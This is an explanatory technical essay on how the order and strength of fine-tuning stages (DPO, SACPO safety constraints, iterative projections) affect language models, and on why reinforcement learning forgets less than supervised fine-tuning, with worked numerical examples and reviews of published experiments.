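The mistake is easy to make with LoRA. According to an older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training tool, if the user supplies no reference model, the software unloads the adapter (the added low-rank matrices) and uses the remaining model as the reference. If that adapter contains the safety stage, the reference is the model from before safety training. The manual's solutions include merging the adapter into the main weights first, or loading a second copy of it as the reference. In the August 2026 edition, the default reference is the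 model's state just before DPO training starts, as the theorem requires.

Keeping the original model as the reference throughout is harmless if each new reward includes the old ones. Kang analyses one such procedure, which collects preferences in rounds. Each round refits the reward to all the preferences collected so far and penalises departures from the original model.

Some reinforcement learning uses no reference model. For example, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives settings for Group Sequence Policy Optimization with a KL coefficient of zero. Korbak and colleagues show that, without the KL penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward. In the example, a helpfulness stage without the penalty would eliminate refusals, and any split between careful and unguarded answers would be equally optimal. Training that started from the safety-trained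 model might well keep careful answers more likely than unguarded ones, but this would depend on the path that training took.

### A safety constraint as a second stage

In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) base a training method, SACPO, on the additivity of tilts. They aim to maximise the average helpfulness reward r minus a penalty β D(q‖p), while keeping the average of a safety score g at or above a threshold b. They assume that some policy exceeds the threshold, which is plausible because a model can refuse many requests. Under this assumption, there is a multiplier λ*, which converts the safety score into units of reward, such that the constrained optimum also maximises the average of r + λ*g minus the penalty.

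Their Theorem 1 expresses that optimum in terms of q_r, the policy trained on helpfulness alone:

q*(y|x) = q_r(y|x) exp(λ* g(x,y)/β) / Y(x)

where Y(x) normalises. The proof splits exp((r + λ*g)/β) into two factors and recognises p times the first, once normalised, as q_r. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness with coefficient β and then for safety with coefficient β/λ*, using q_r as the reference. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) restates the result for DPO, where the reference and the coefficient are the only parts of the loss that change. Wachi and colleagues remark that a commutative law holds, so safety can also come first, and they extend the theorem to several safety scores.

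If safety training comes first, it has to push the share of unguarded answers below the limit, because helpfulness training will raise it again. In the three-response example, if the limit is 15.2%, safety training has to bring the share down to 11.1%. The multiplier λ* depends on both objectives and on the original model, so a developer can't find it from the safety stage alone. Wachi and colleagues instead tried several values of β/λ, as well as a variant that averages the weights of two models.

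The theorem needs the penalty to be D(q‖p), with the trained policy first, which the literature calls reverse KL. With D(p‖q) instead, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

q(y) = p(y) β / (ν − r(y))

where ν is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Since ν depends on the policy from which the stage starts, so does the factor that each response receives. Suppose both rewards are 1 for the responses they favour and 0 for the rest, and choose the two coefficients (0.254 for safety and 0.392 for helpfulness) so that each stage, run first, has the same effect as before. After the safety stage, helpfulness training favours its responses by a factor of 4.53 instead of 4. After the helpfulness stage, safety training favours its responses by 9.29 instead of 8. Unguarded answers end at 15.4% with safety first and 13.3% with helpfulness first.

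Real training has to estimate r and g from data, and small errors can change the policy substantially. Each response's probability differs from its ideal value by a factor proportional to exp(error/β). If the estimate overrates an unguarded answer by 0.05, the odds of that answer relative to a correctly scored response rise by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.01.

Wachi and colleagues derive bounds with the same exponential form. Let e(y) bound the error in the safety score, and let Γ(y) bound the combined error from the reward, the safety score and the multiplier. If the final policy meets the threshold according to the estimated score, its true average safety falls short by at most

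average under q* of e(y) exp(2Γ(y)/β)

With e = 0.02 and Γ = 0.05 throughout, this bound is about 0.05 at β = 0.1, but about 440 at β = 0.01, which is too large to guarantee anything. The bound on lost helpfulness contains a similar exponential. Both are worst-case bounds that hold with high probability when the true scores are linear in a known set of features. They also assume that training finds the exact optimum for the estimated scores, so they don't cover failures of optimisation.

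### The test on Alpaca-7B

Wachi and colleagues tested both orders on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used DPO for both stages, training on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with more than 30,000 expert evaluations in which annotators ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. This suits the theory because both stages cover the same prompts and responses. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, using 129 benign prompts from AlpacaEval for helpfulness and 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers for harmlessness. The researchers used separate sets because safety-trained models in early trials received higher helpfulness ratings than they thought the models deserved.

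They found broadly comparable performance in either order, which they consider consistent with the theory. But most of their runs don't test commutation directly, because the first stage's coefficient was 0.1 when helpfulness came first and 0.01 when safety came first. Only one pair of runs used the same two strengths in opposite orders.

| Training | β for helpfulness | β for safety | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
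|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.1 | – | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safety only | – | 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 0.1 | 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.01 | 67.2% | 80.7% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 0.01 | 0.01 | 42.8% | 69.6% |

(The published results label the fourth run's helpfulness coefficient 0.05, a value that already appears in the row above it. The paper's list of settings implies 0.1.)

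The matched pair differs by 4.5 percentage points in helpfulness and 1.4 in harmlessness, or about six prompts out of 129 and one out of 83. With so few prompts, the sampling error on a single win rate is about four points. Wachi and colleagues report much smaller standard deviations, but these come from having GPT-4 judge the responses three times and don't include variation between training runs. The result is consistent with the order of the stages not mattering, but it is a weak test of that. In this case, the later helpfulness stage also preserved safety almost completely, with harmlessness going from 81.1% to 80.7%.

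The last row is the clear exception. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the model may have been unable to represent the target policy, or that DPO may have optimised poorly, but say they have no definitive explanation. There is no matching run with helpfulness first and both coefficients at 0.01, so this one can't show that order caused the problem. It does show that training didn't behave like an exact tilt, in which reducing β should never lower the average of the reward being trained. This helpfulness stage, the strongest they ran, lowered the helpfulness win rate from 60.5% to 42.8%, below the starting model's 50%. Poor optimisation would explain the drop, as would a mismatch between helpfulness as reflected in the preference data and helpfulness as GPT-4 scored it on different prompts.

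Changing the safety-stage algorithm also made a large difference. After DPO for helpfulness, safety training with DPO gave a harmlessness win rate of 79.3% at β/λ = 0.01, while Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual responses marked good or bad, gave 45.4%. If both algorithms had exactly optimised the same safety score, they would have produced the same policy.

### Where real stages depart from the conditions

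Two stages that stop short of the optimum can still give the same model in either order. If each run moved the log-odds half as far as the optimum requires, whatever the starting point, the stages would be weaker tilts, which still commute. Order matters when the size of the shift depends on the starting policy. Suppose a stage rewards careful answers, which the original model gives with probability 0.001. A sample of 100 responses has a 9.5% chance of containing one. If an earlier stage has already raised the probability to 0.05, the chance is 99.4%. The stage could therefore do almost nothing if run first but work well if run second.

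The exact optimum may also not exist. If annotators always prefer a refusal to an unguarded answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between their log-probabilities grows, so the outcome depends on when training stops. Tamine and colleagues therefore assume that the loss has a finite minimum. Identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, avoids this problem by using a squared loss, which is lowest at a finite gap. Even where the optimum exists, the network may be unable to represent it. The first stage then produces an approximation, which the second stage tilts, and the errors can differ between the two orders.

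The data must cover comparisons between responses as well as the responses themselves. If the safety data compare refusals only with unguarded answers, they determine the ratio between those two but don't determine the careful answer's score. Many policies then minimise the loss equally well, and which one training finds may depend on the starting weights. Tamine and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the best scores are unique up to a constant for each prompt. They also assume that the original model gives every response a nonzero probability. A stage that gave unguarded answers zero probability would commute with helpfulness training and survive it, since no finite factor can raise a probability of zero. But a network usually gives such responses a tiny probability, which a later stage with a small β can multiply enormously.

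The effect of order is hard to isolate in practice. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that models trained with the last two stages in opposite orders were clearly different, but it does not attribute the difference to order because it had only one run per order.

The last condition is that each stage has a fixed strength, which β alone doesn't always determine. The DPO tool from Hugging Face has an option that periodically updates the reference model during a stage. If a helpfulness stage reached its optimum, reset its reference to the resulting model and then reached the new optimum, it would apply its factor of 4 twice, for a total of 16. The two orders would still give matching models if both did this, but a joint run based on the nominal β would not match them. If a stage instead trains until a measured rate reaches its target,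 its strength depends on the policy it starts from, so order can matter even when every stage is exact.

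## When meeting a second target breaks the first

Suppose a developer trains a model until 90% of its answers to some request are safe, then trains it until 90% are helpful. Each stage multiplies the odds of the answers it favours by the factor needed to reach its target. That factor depends on the model the previous stage produced, so swapping the stages usually changes the final model. The order wouldn't matter if each stage applied a fixed factor exactly.

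### The same two targets in both orders

Suppose every answer is either safe or unsafe, and either helpful or unhelpful. The starting model's answers are safe and helpful with probability 0.3, safe and unhelpful with probability 0.2, unsafe and helpful with probability 0.4, and unsafe and unhelpful with probability 0.1. If each stage is an exact I-projection, safety training multiplies the probabilities of all safe answers by one factor and those of all unsafe answers by another, and helpfulness training does the same for helpful and unhelpful answers.

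| Policy | Safe, helpful | Safe, unhelpful | Unsafe, helpful | Unsafe, unhelpful | Total safe | Total helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 50% | 70% |
| Safety to 90% | 0.540 | 0.360 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 90% | 62% |
| … then helpfulness to 90% | 0.784 | 0.095 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 87.9% | 90% |
| Helpfulness to 90% | 0.386 | 0.067 | 0.514 | 0.033 | 45.2% | 90% |
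| … then safety to 90% | 0.767 | 0.133 | 0.094 | 0.006 | 90% | 86.1% |
| Nearest policy that meets both | 0.804 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.004 | 90% | 90% |

When safety comes first, safety training multiplies the share of safe answers by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the share of unsafe ones by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Most of the unsafe answers were helpful, so helpfulness drops to 62%. Helpfulness training then multiplies the share of helpful answers by 0.9/0.62 ≈ 1.45 and the share of unhelpful ones by 0.1/0.38 ≈ 0.26. This lowers safety from 90% to 87.9%, which means 21% more unsafe answers than after the safety stage. In either order, the model meets the second target but no longer meets the first.

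Safety training multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 9 if it comes first and by 10.9 if it comes second. Helpfulness training multiplies the odds of a helpful answer by 3.9 if it comes first and by 5.5 if it comes second. A developer who fixed the factors at 9 for safety and 3.9 for helpfulness would get the same model in either order, but it would miss both targets, at 88.1% safe and 86.3% helpful.

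The safety stage can overshoot to compensate, as it can when stages have fixed strength. If safety training continues until the model is 91.8% safe, training it to 90% helpfulness afterwards leaves it exactly 90% safe.

### How the covariance sets the direction of change

Let p be the policy when the second stage starts, and g(y) the score that this stage rewards. As training proceeds, the strength t of the tilt grows from zero:

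q_t(y) = p(y) exp(t g(y)) / Z(t)

Write E_t for the average under q_t. The derivative of ln Z(t) is E_t[g], so

d/dt ln q_t(y) = g(y) − E_t[g]

A response gains probability while its score is above the current average and loses it while its score is below. For the average of the first objective, f, this gives

d/dt E_t[f] = Σ f(y) q_t(y) (g(y) − E_t[g]) = E_t[fg] − E_t[f] E_t[g]

The right-hand side is the covariance of f and g under the current policy. If it is negative, the second stage is lowering the first objective's average at that moment. If it is zero, the average is holding steady, and if it is positive, the average is rising. Experiments on real models have found both decreases and increases.

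In the example, the covariance of safety and helpfulness is 0.54 − 0.90 × 0.62 = −0.018 after the safety stage and shrinks to −0.007 by the end of helpfulness training. As the strength t rises to ln 5.5 ≈ 1.71, the covariance averages −0.0125, and multiplying the two gives the 2.1-point loss. The loss can also be calculated more directly. After the safety stage, 87.1% of the helpful answers are safe, against 94.7% of the unhelpful ones, and the second stage moves 28% of the total probability from the unhelpful group to the helpful one.

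With two yes-or-no features, the sign of the covariance never changes during these stages. Neither stage alters the cross-product ratio, (0.3 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.4) = 0.375, and a ratio below 1 always means negative covariance. So more rounds of the same two kinds of training can't make safety and helpfulness positively correlated. A stage with a different objective could, such as one that specifically rewards answers that are both safe and helpful.

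With graded scores, the covariance can change sign during training, so a covariance of zero at the start does not guarantee that safety will be preserved. Suppose 90% of answers are safe and score 1 for helpfulness, while half of the unsafe answers score 0 and half score 2. The covariance is zero, so the first small step of helpfulness training does not reduce safety. But as the tilt grows, it favours the unsafe answers that score 2, and at t = 2 only 71% of answers are safe.

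Training shifts probability between responses to the same prompt, so the effect of helpfulness training on average safety depends on the covariance of safety and helpfulness within each prompt, averaged over prompts. A correlation computed on pooled data can have the wrong sign. Suppose half the prompts are harmless, with answers that are always safe and 90% helpful. The other half are dangerous, and the model's answers to them are safe and helpful 10% of the time, safe and unhelpful 40%, unsafe and helpful 30%, and unsafe and unhelpful 20%. Pooled over all prompts, the covariance is +0.0125. Within prompts, it is 0 for the harmless ones and −0.10 for the dangerous ones, which averages to −0.05, so helpfulness training initially reduces average safety at a rate of 0.05.

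### When projections commute

For moment constraints, the two stages commute exactly when each one, run second, preserves the other's constraint. Fixed-strength stages, by contrast, can commute while reducing each other's gains. The last stage always meets its own target, so if both orders end in the same policy, that policy meets both targets. This proves that stages that commute preserve each other's constraints. Proving the converse requires a fact about nested constraints.

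Suppose constraint A fixes harmful answers at 10%, and constraint B fixes harmful answers at 10% and severely harmful ones at 1%. Every policy that satisfies B also satisfies A. Let p_A be the projection of p onto A. By the Pythagorean identity, every q that satisfies B has

D(q‖p) = D(q‖p_A) + D(p_A‖p)

The last term is the same for every policy in B, so the policy in B nearest to p_A is also the one nearest to p. Projecting onto A and then B therefore gives the same result as projecting directly onto B. In the other order, the projection onto B already satisfies A, so the second stage changes nothing. Nested constraints therefore commute. Csiszar calls the result the transitivity of I-projection.

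Let A and B be any two moment constraints, and suppose that training to A and then to B leaves A intact. The final policy is the nearest to p_A among those that satisfy B. Since it also satisfies A, it is the nearest to p_A among those that satisfy both. These policies are a subset of those that satisfy A, so by transitivity the final policy is also the projection of p onto that subset. If training in the reverse order preserves B, the same argument gives the same policy, so the stages commute.

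Outright exclusions pass the test, because each one only deletes responses and rescales the rest. Excluding everything outside S and then everything outside T restricts p to the responses in both. The order makes no difference as long as p gives some of those responses positive probability. But the order can matter when one constraint is an exclusion and the other is an average. If the first stage in the example removes unsafe answers entirely, helpfulness training to 90% can't bring them back. If helpfulness training comes first, removing unsafe answers afterwards reduces helpfulness to 85.3%.

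The last case is two features that are independent under the starting policy. Let a(u) be the probability that f has the value u and b(v) the probability that g has the value v. Under independence their joint probability is a(u)b(v). A tilt by f changes this to

[a(u) exp(λu)/Z] b(v)

so f and g are still independent and the distribution of g is what it was. The second stage then needs the same strength wherever it comes, and it leaves the average of f alone. If the starting model's probabilities were 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15, still 50% safe and 70% helpful, both orders would end at 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. For two yes-or-no features, independence is the same thing as zero covariance. For graded scores it is a stronger condition, which the example that ended at 71% safe doesn't meet.

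### Alternating between the targets

If one pass breaks the first target, the developer can restore it by repeating that stage. After one safety stage and one helpfulness stage, a second safety stage brings the example to 90% safe and 89.9% helpful. A second helpfulness stage then brings it to 89.99% safe and 90% helpful. Starting with helpfulness leads to the same limit, shown in the last row of the table.

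Statisticians have long used this procedure, called iterative proportional fitting, on tables of counts. It rescales each row to match its required total, then each column, which usually changes the row totals, so the two steps are repeated. Kruithof introduced it in 1937 to estimate telephone traffic between exchanges, according to *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices* (Brossard and Leuridan, 2016). Fienberg, in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, credits Deming and Stephan, who proposed it in 1940 for survey tables whose true totals were known from elsewhere. *Contingency tables with prescribed marginals* recounts that they meant it to minimise a chi-square expression, but Stephan reported two years later that it doesn't. It minimises KL divergence, and each rescaling is an I-projection, as Ireland and Kullback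 showed in 1968.

Their proof of convergence had a gap, which Csiszar pointed out while proving a more general theorem. It covers any finite number of moment constraints, visited in a cycle, provided that there are finitely many possible responses and that some policy meets all the constraints using only responses the starting policy can give. Let q* be the projection of p onto the set of policies that meet every constraint, and let q_n be the policy after n stages. Since q* satisfies whichever constraint the nth stage enforces, the Pythagorean identity gives

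D(q*‖q_{n−1}) = D(q*‖q_n) + D(q_n‖q_{n−1})

Each stage therefore brings the policy closer to q* by exactly the size of its step. The steps sum to at most D(q*‖p), which is finite, so they shrink to zero, and any limit of the sequence must satisfy every constraint. By transitivity, q* is also the projection of every q_n, so the sequence can't have any other limit.

In the example with safety first, the divergence D(q*‖q_n) falls from 0.572 to 0.204, then 0.0023, then 0.00001. Real stages take far more compute than rescaling four numbers, so few developers would run many complete rounds, though some researchers interleave short steps of SFT and DPO.

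### Bounds need a correction

A developer usually wants at least 90%, not exactly 90%. This makes no difference in the example, because each stage lowers performance on the other's objective and both bounds keep binding. It can make a difference when safety and helpfulness improve together.

Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.4 for answers that are safe and helpful, 0.1 for safe and unhelpful, 0.1 for unsafe and helpful, and 0.4 for neither. The requirements are at least 60% safe and at least 90% helpful. Helpfulness training alone reaches 90% helpful and also raises safety to 74%, so a later safety stage changes nothing. If safety training comes first, it raises safety to 60%, and helpfulness training then raises it to 80%. Both final models meet both requirements, and further alternation changes neither model. Each stage therefore preserves the other's constraint, but the order still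 affects the final model. Training on safety first also moves the model further from the starting policy than necessary, a distance of 0.380 rather than 0.368.

Alternating between two bounds can fail even when one implies the other. Bhattacharya (2006), in *An Iterative Procedure for General Probability Measures to Obtain I-Projections*, starts from the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and requires the averages of x and x² both to be at least 0.7. On this interval x² is never larger than x, so the second requirement implies the first, and the correct answer is a tilt by x² alone, with density proportional to exp(3.932x²). Projecting onto the requirement for x first and then the one for x² gives a density proportional to exp(2.672x + 1.943x²). The initial tilt by x is unnecessary, but plain alternation never removes it.

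*An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets* (Dykstra, 1985) gives a method that undoes earlier reweighting. Before projecting onto a constraint again, it cancels the reweighting from the previous projection onto that constraint. In the policy example, the second round begins by undoing the safety tilt. This leaves the starting policy with only a helpfulness tilt. That policy is 73% safe, which already meets the bound, so the method adds no new safety tilt. It then cancels the helpfulness tilt, which returns the model to its starting policy, and projects onto 90% helpfulness to get the correct answer.

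Bhattacharya and Dykstra show in *A Fenchel Duality Aspect* that the method is intuitive in its dual form, which for bounds on averages means searching over the strengths of the tilts. Each step sets one strength to its best value while holding the others fixed, and may reduce it to zero, whereas plain alternation can only add to a strength. When the target is a fixed average, the correction is unnecessary because a projection chooses whatever total strength meets the target, whether or not part of it was cancelled beforehand.

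Ordinary fine-tuning has no step that cancels an earlier stage. To cancel a safety stage, a developer would have to keep the models from before and after it and divide one model's probabilities by the other's. Otherwise, the model keeps the caution it learned in that stage even when a later stage has made it redundant.

### When no policy meets both targets

Some requests may have no answer that is both safe and helpful. If the starting policy gives such answers zero probability, no tilt can give them a positive probability, so the two targets are compatible only if they add up to at most 100%. More generally, Brossard and Leuridan show that row and column targets are incompatible exactly when the table has a block of zeros whose row and column targets add up to more than 100%.

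Their small examples apply directly to a model that gives safe but unhelpful answers, unsafe but helpful ones and answers that are neither, each with probability one third. With targets of 50% safe and 50% helpful, alternation converges slowly. The answers that are neither have to disappear, and after n stages their share is still 1/(2n + 2), or about 0.5% after 100 stages. With targets of two thirds each, alternation never converges. After many stages, the model is very close to two thirds safe and one third helpful after each safety stage, and the reverse after each helpfulness stage. If both targets are 90%, it swings between 90% safe with 10% helpful and 10% safe with 90% helpful. In the long run, the result depends only on which stage came last, not on which came first. *Limit points of the iterative scaling procedure* (2012) notes that alternation between rows and columns has at most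 two limits, and gives an algorithm that finds them directly.

Language models give almost every response a tiny probability, which completely changes this prediction. Suppose answers scored as both safe and helpful start with a probability of one in a million, and the other three kinds split the rest equally. The two 90% targets are then compatible, and after four exact rounds these answers make up 78% of the total. If the scorer misjudged them, the model has learned to exploit that error. But real training would probably never sample such rare answers, and the model would then swing between the targets as if they were incompatible.

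Two targets are easier to meet together when they apply to averages over many requests. A model can average 90% on both safety and helpfulness as long as no more than 20% of requests lack an answer that is both safe and helpful, assuming it can answer the rest perfectly.

### The same problem in changing one's mind

Philosophers met this order dependence in a rule that Richard Jeffrey proposed for evidence that shifts a belief without settling it. The evidence assigns new probabilities to a set of mutually exclusive possibilities, such as rain and no rain, and everything else keeps its proportions within each possibility:

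q(y) = p(y) × (new probability of y's group) / (old probability of y's group)

This is the formula for a stage trained to a target on a yes-or-no feature, and the two-by-two table is also an example of Jeffrey conditioning. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) cites Diaconis and Zabell (1982) for the fact that the order of such updates can change the result. In its example, two reports about the same variable contradict each other, and the later one replaces the earlier. Likewise, if two fine-tuning stages set different refusal rates for the same requests, the later rate would replace the earlier one. The paper suggests mixing the contradictory reports and updating on them together, which for fine-tuning would mean agreeing on one target before training.

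The alternative to Jeffrey's rule, which the literature associates with Judea Pearl, treats uncertain evidence as a likelihood that multiplies the prior belief. It corresponds to a fine-tuning stage of fixed strength, and the order of such updates does not affect the result. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule is for correcting a belief and Pearl's for improving one. Under Jeffrey's rule, being told what one already believes changes nothing. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) adds that repeating the same evidence has no further effect under that rule, whereas under Pearl's rule it counts again. Similarly, repeating a reward stage has a further effect, but repeating a projection does not.

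It is easy to pick the wrong quantity to hold fixed. Wagner (2021), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, reports that Jeffrey himself made a subtle error when he tried to make successive updates commute using "relevance quotients", the ratios of new to old probabilities. One difficulty is that a ratio of 1.8 takes a safety rate of 50% to 90% but would take 60% to 108%. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor avoids this problem. A factor of 9 takes 50% to 90% and 60% to 93%.

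## Why reinforcement learning forgets less than training on demonstrations

Several research groups have found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) damages a model's earlier abilities more than reinforcement learning does, even when both teach the new task equally well. The most likely reason is that their training responses come from different sources. SFT moves the model towards responses that a person or another model wrote. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that it trains on responses the current model has just produced, so it mostly changes how often the model gives answers it was already giving. Neither the SFT loss nor a plain reward includes a term for preserving what the model learned in earlier stages, so both methods preserve it only as a side effect.

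### Two routes to a correct answer

Suppose a model p answers a chemistry question with a short correct answer 30% of the time, a long correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The demonstrations come from another model that always gives the long answer. If SFT fits them perfectly, the new policy q is (0, 1, 0), and its KL divergence from the original, D(q‖p), is ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Removing the wrong answers from p and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), which is just as accurate but has a divergence of only ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

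The two methods also push on rare responses very differently. Suppose training adjusts a separate score, or logit, for each response, and the policy is proportional to the exponentials of the logits. An SFT step raises the logit of the demonstrated answer at the rate 1 − q(y), which is 0.9 for the long answer and would be 0.999 for an answer the model gives once in a thousand times. Policy gradient, the standard method in reinforcement learning, changes a logit at the average rate

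q(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward starts at 0.4. The long answer's logit then rises at a rate of 0.06, while the logit of a correct answer with probability 0.001 rises at only 0.0006. Policy gradient therefore barely changes the logits of the answers the model gives least often, which are the ones SFT raises fastest.

### Policy gradient as repeated projection

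*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning forgets less because it favours solutions close to the starting policy. Its theory covers a single prompt and a reward of 1 or 0. It starts from a lemma that sampling from a policy and discarding the incorrect responses gives the policy's I-projection onto the set of perfectly accurate policies, which is the member of that set closest to it in KL divergence. Here, this filtered model gives the three responses probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

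Let s be the filtered version of the current policy q, and let A be the share of q's responses that are correct. Since q(y)r(y) = A s(y), the gradient of the average reward is

Σ q(y) r(y) ∇ln q(y) = A Σ s(y) ∇ln q(y)

The sum on the right is the direction in which SFT on samples from s would move the model, so a policy-gradient step is an SFT step on the model's own correct responses.

Repeating this alternates between two projections. An I-projection takes the current policy to its filtered version, and an M-projection finds the policy that best fits this version among those the network can represent. According to the theorem, the process converges to the policy q with the smallest D(q‖p) among the perfectly accurate policies the network can represent, where p is the starting policy. A network that could represent every policy would get there in one round.

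The theorem depends on which policies the network can represent. The main text requires a "convex family" and gives exponential families as an example. An exponential family contains every exponential tilt of p by a fixed set of features, and is usually not convex in the ordinary sense. For example, the policies in which an answer's warmth is independent of its length form an exponential family. Averaging a policy whose answers are nearly always warm and long with one whose answers are nearly always cold and short gives a policy in which warmth and length are correlated, so the average lies outside the family. Exponential families are closed under geometric mixing, which multiplies powers of two policies' probabilities and renormalises. Appendix A therefore requires an "e-flat" family, meaning one that is flat in terms of log-probabilities.

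The appendix also requires every policy in the family to give every response some probability, and the family to contain a perfectly accurate policy. These conditions contradict each other whenever a wrong response exists, because a perfectly accurate policy gives it zero probability. Including the family's limits removes the contradiction, but the conclusion can then be false. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.3, correct answer B with probability 0.2 and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Training can change only one number t, which starts at 0 and turns these probabilities into weights of 0.3e^(−t), 0.2e^t and 0.5e^(−t/2) before rescaling. The model approaches always giving A as t goes to −∞ and always giving B as t goes to +∞. The policy that always gives A is closer to the starting policy, with a divergence of 1.20 compared with 1.61 for the policy that always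 gives B. But lowering t to −0.5 reduces accuracy from 50% to 49%, because the wrong answer becomes more likely as well as A. Policy gradient therefore raises t and ends at the policy that always gives B, as does exact alternation between the projections.

The theorem also assumes that each round finds the M-projection exactly, or with errors that have a finite sum. Real training usually takes one small step per batch. In the chemistry example, the short answer's logit initially rises three times as fast as the long answer's. An exact projection would keep the ratio of short to long answers at 3:1, but gradient ascent on the logits raises it to about 24:1 by the time 99% of the answers are correct. Shenfeld and colleagues also acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form e-flat families. The theorem gives a reason to expect training to favour nearby policies, but it doesn't guarantee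 this in practice.

### Comparing the methods at equal performance

A method that learns less will often forget less, so a fair comparison has to hold performance on the new task constant. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. For reinforcement learning on the language tasks, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) without a KL penalty. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

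To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six benchmarks of general ability, including common sense, factual knowledge and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Reinforcement learning left these scores nearly unchanged as performance on the new task improved, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered them. The contrast was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large drops in the benchmark scores. On the chemistry questions, SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

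Training language models to convergence many times takes too much compute, so the researchers also built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A small network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 6. The researchers first trained the network jointly on this task and on labelling pictures of clothes, then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes.

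One set of demonstrations labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. A network that spread its answers evenly over the five correct digits would have to move by ln 5 ≈ 1.61 to fit these labels, even though every answer it gave was already correct. Another set used two labels for each parity, which would require a move of ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. Reinforcement learning rewarded any correct digit, so it required no such move.

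### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting in ParityMNIST against D(p‖q) on the digit images, where p is the network before the extra training and q is the network after it. The results from roughly 500 runs per method, including checkpoints saved during training, followed a single curve. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.96). They also compared D(p‖q) with other measures of how far training had moved the network.

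| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
|---|---|
| D(p‖q) on the new task | 0.96 |
| D(q‖p) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Largest stretching effect of the weight change (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Squared-distance measure of change in outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activations (better of two measures) | 0.55 |
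| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The theorem is about minimising D(q‖p), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was D(p‖q), but the gap between their scores is small (0.93 and 0.96 respectively). The researchers also tested the idea that reinforcement learning protects old knowledge by changing only a few weights. In their runs, this sparsity came from a low-precision number format that rounded small updates to zero. At higher precision the sparsity disappeared, and performance stayed the same.

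A more direct test used "oracle" demonstrations, drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting network. The appendix defines closeness by D(p‖q), which is infinite for any perfectly accurate policy if the starting network ever errs. But just short of 100% accuracy, both projections keep the original proportions among the correct labels, so the natural target is again the filtered model. SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did, and SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. In this toy task, the distribution the network learned mattered more than the algorithm.

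The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71 for theirs, but *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across models, methods and tasks, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. A divergence that comes with substantial forgetting on one task can be harmless on another. In the paper's runs with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, one SFT variant trained on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 percentage points on other tasks, while GRPO on an arithmetic puzzle had a divergence of 34.9 and lost only 0.9 points.

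Other 2026 results also count against treating the link between forgetting and KL divergence on the new task as a law. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation between the two on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six runs for each combination of model and dataset. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier performance than an SFT model despite a larger divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift and found nearly equal values, 0.01093 and 0.01092, for two models that retained 83% and 95% of their earlier performance. KL divergence on the new task is still a useful warning sign when comparing runs on the same task.

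### On-policy data, negative examples and selective updates

Unlike SFT, GRPO samples on-policy and also learns from negative examples, by lowering the probability of responses that score below the group average. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by training on the chemistry questions with four objectives.

| | Learns only from correct responses | Also learns from incorrect responses |
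|---|---|---|
| Model's own current responses | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Responses collected beforehand | SFT | SimPO |

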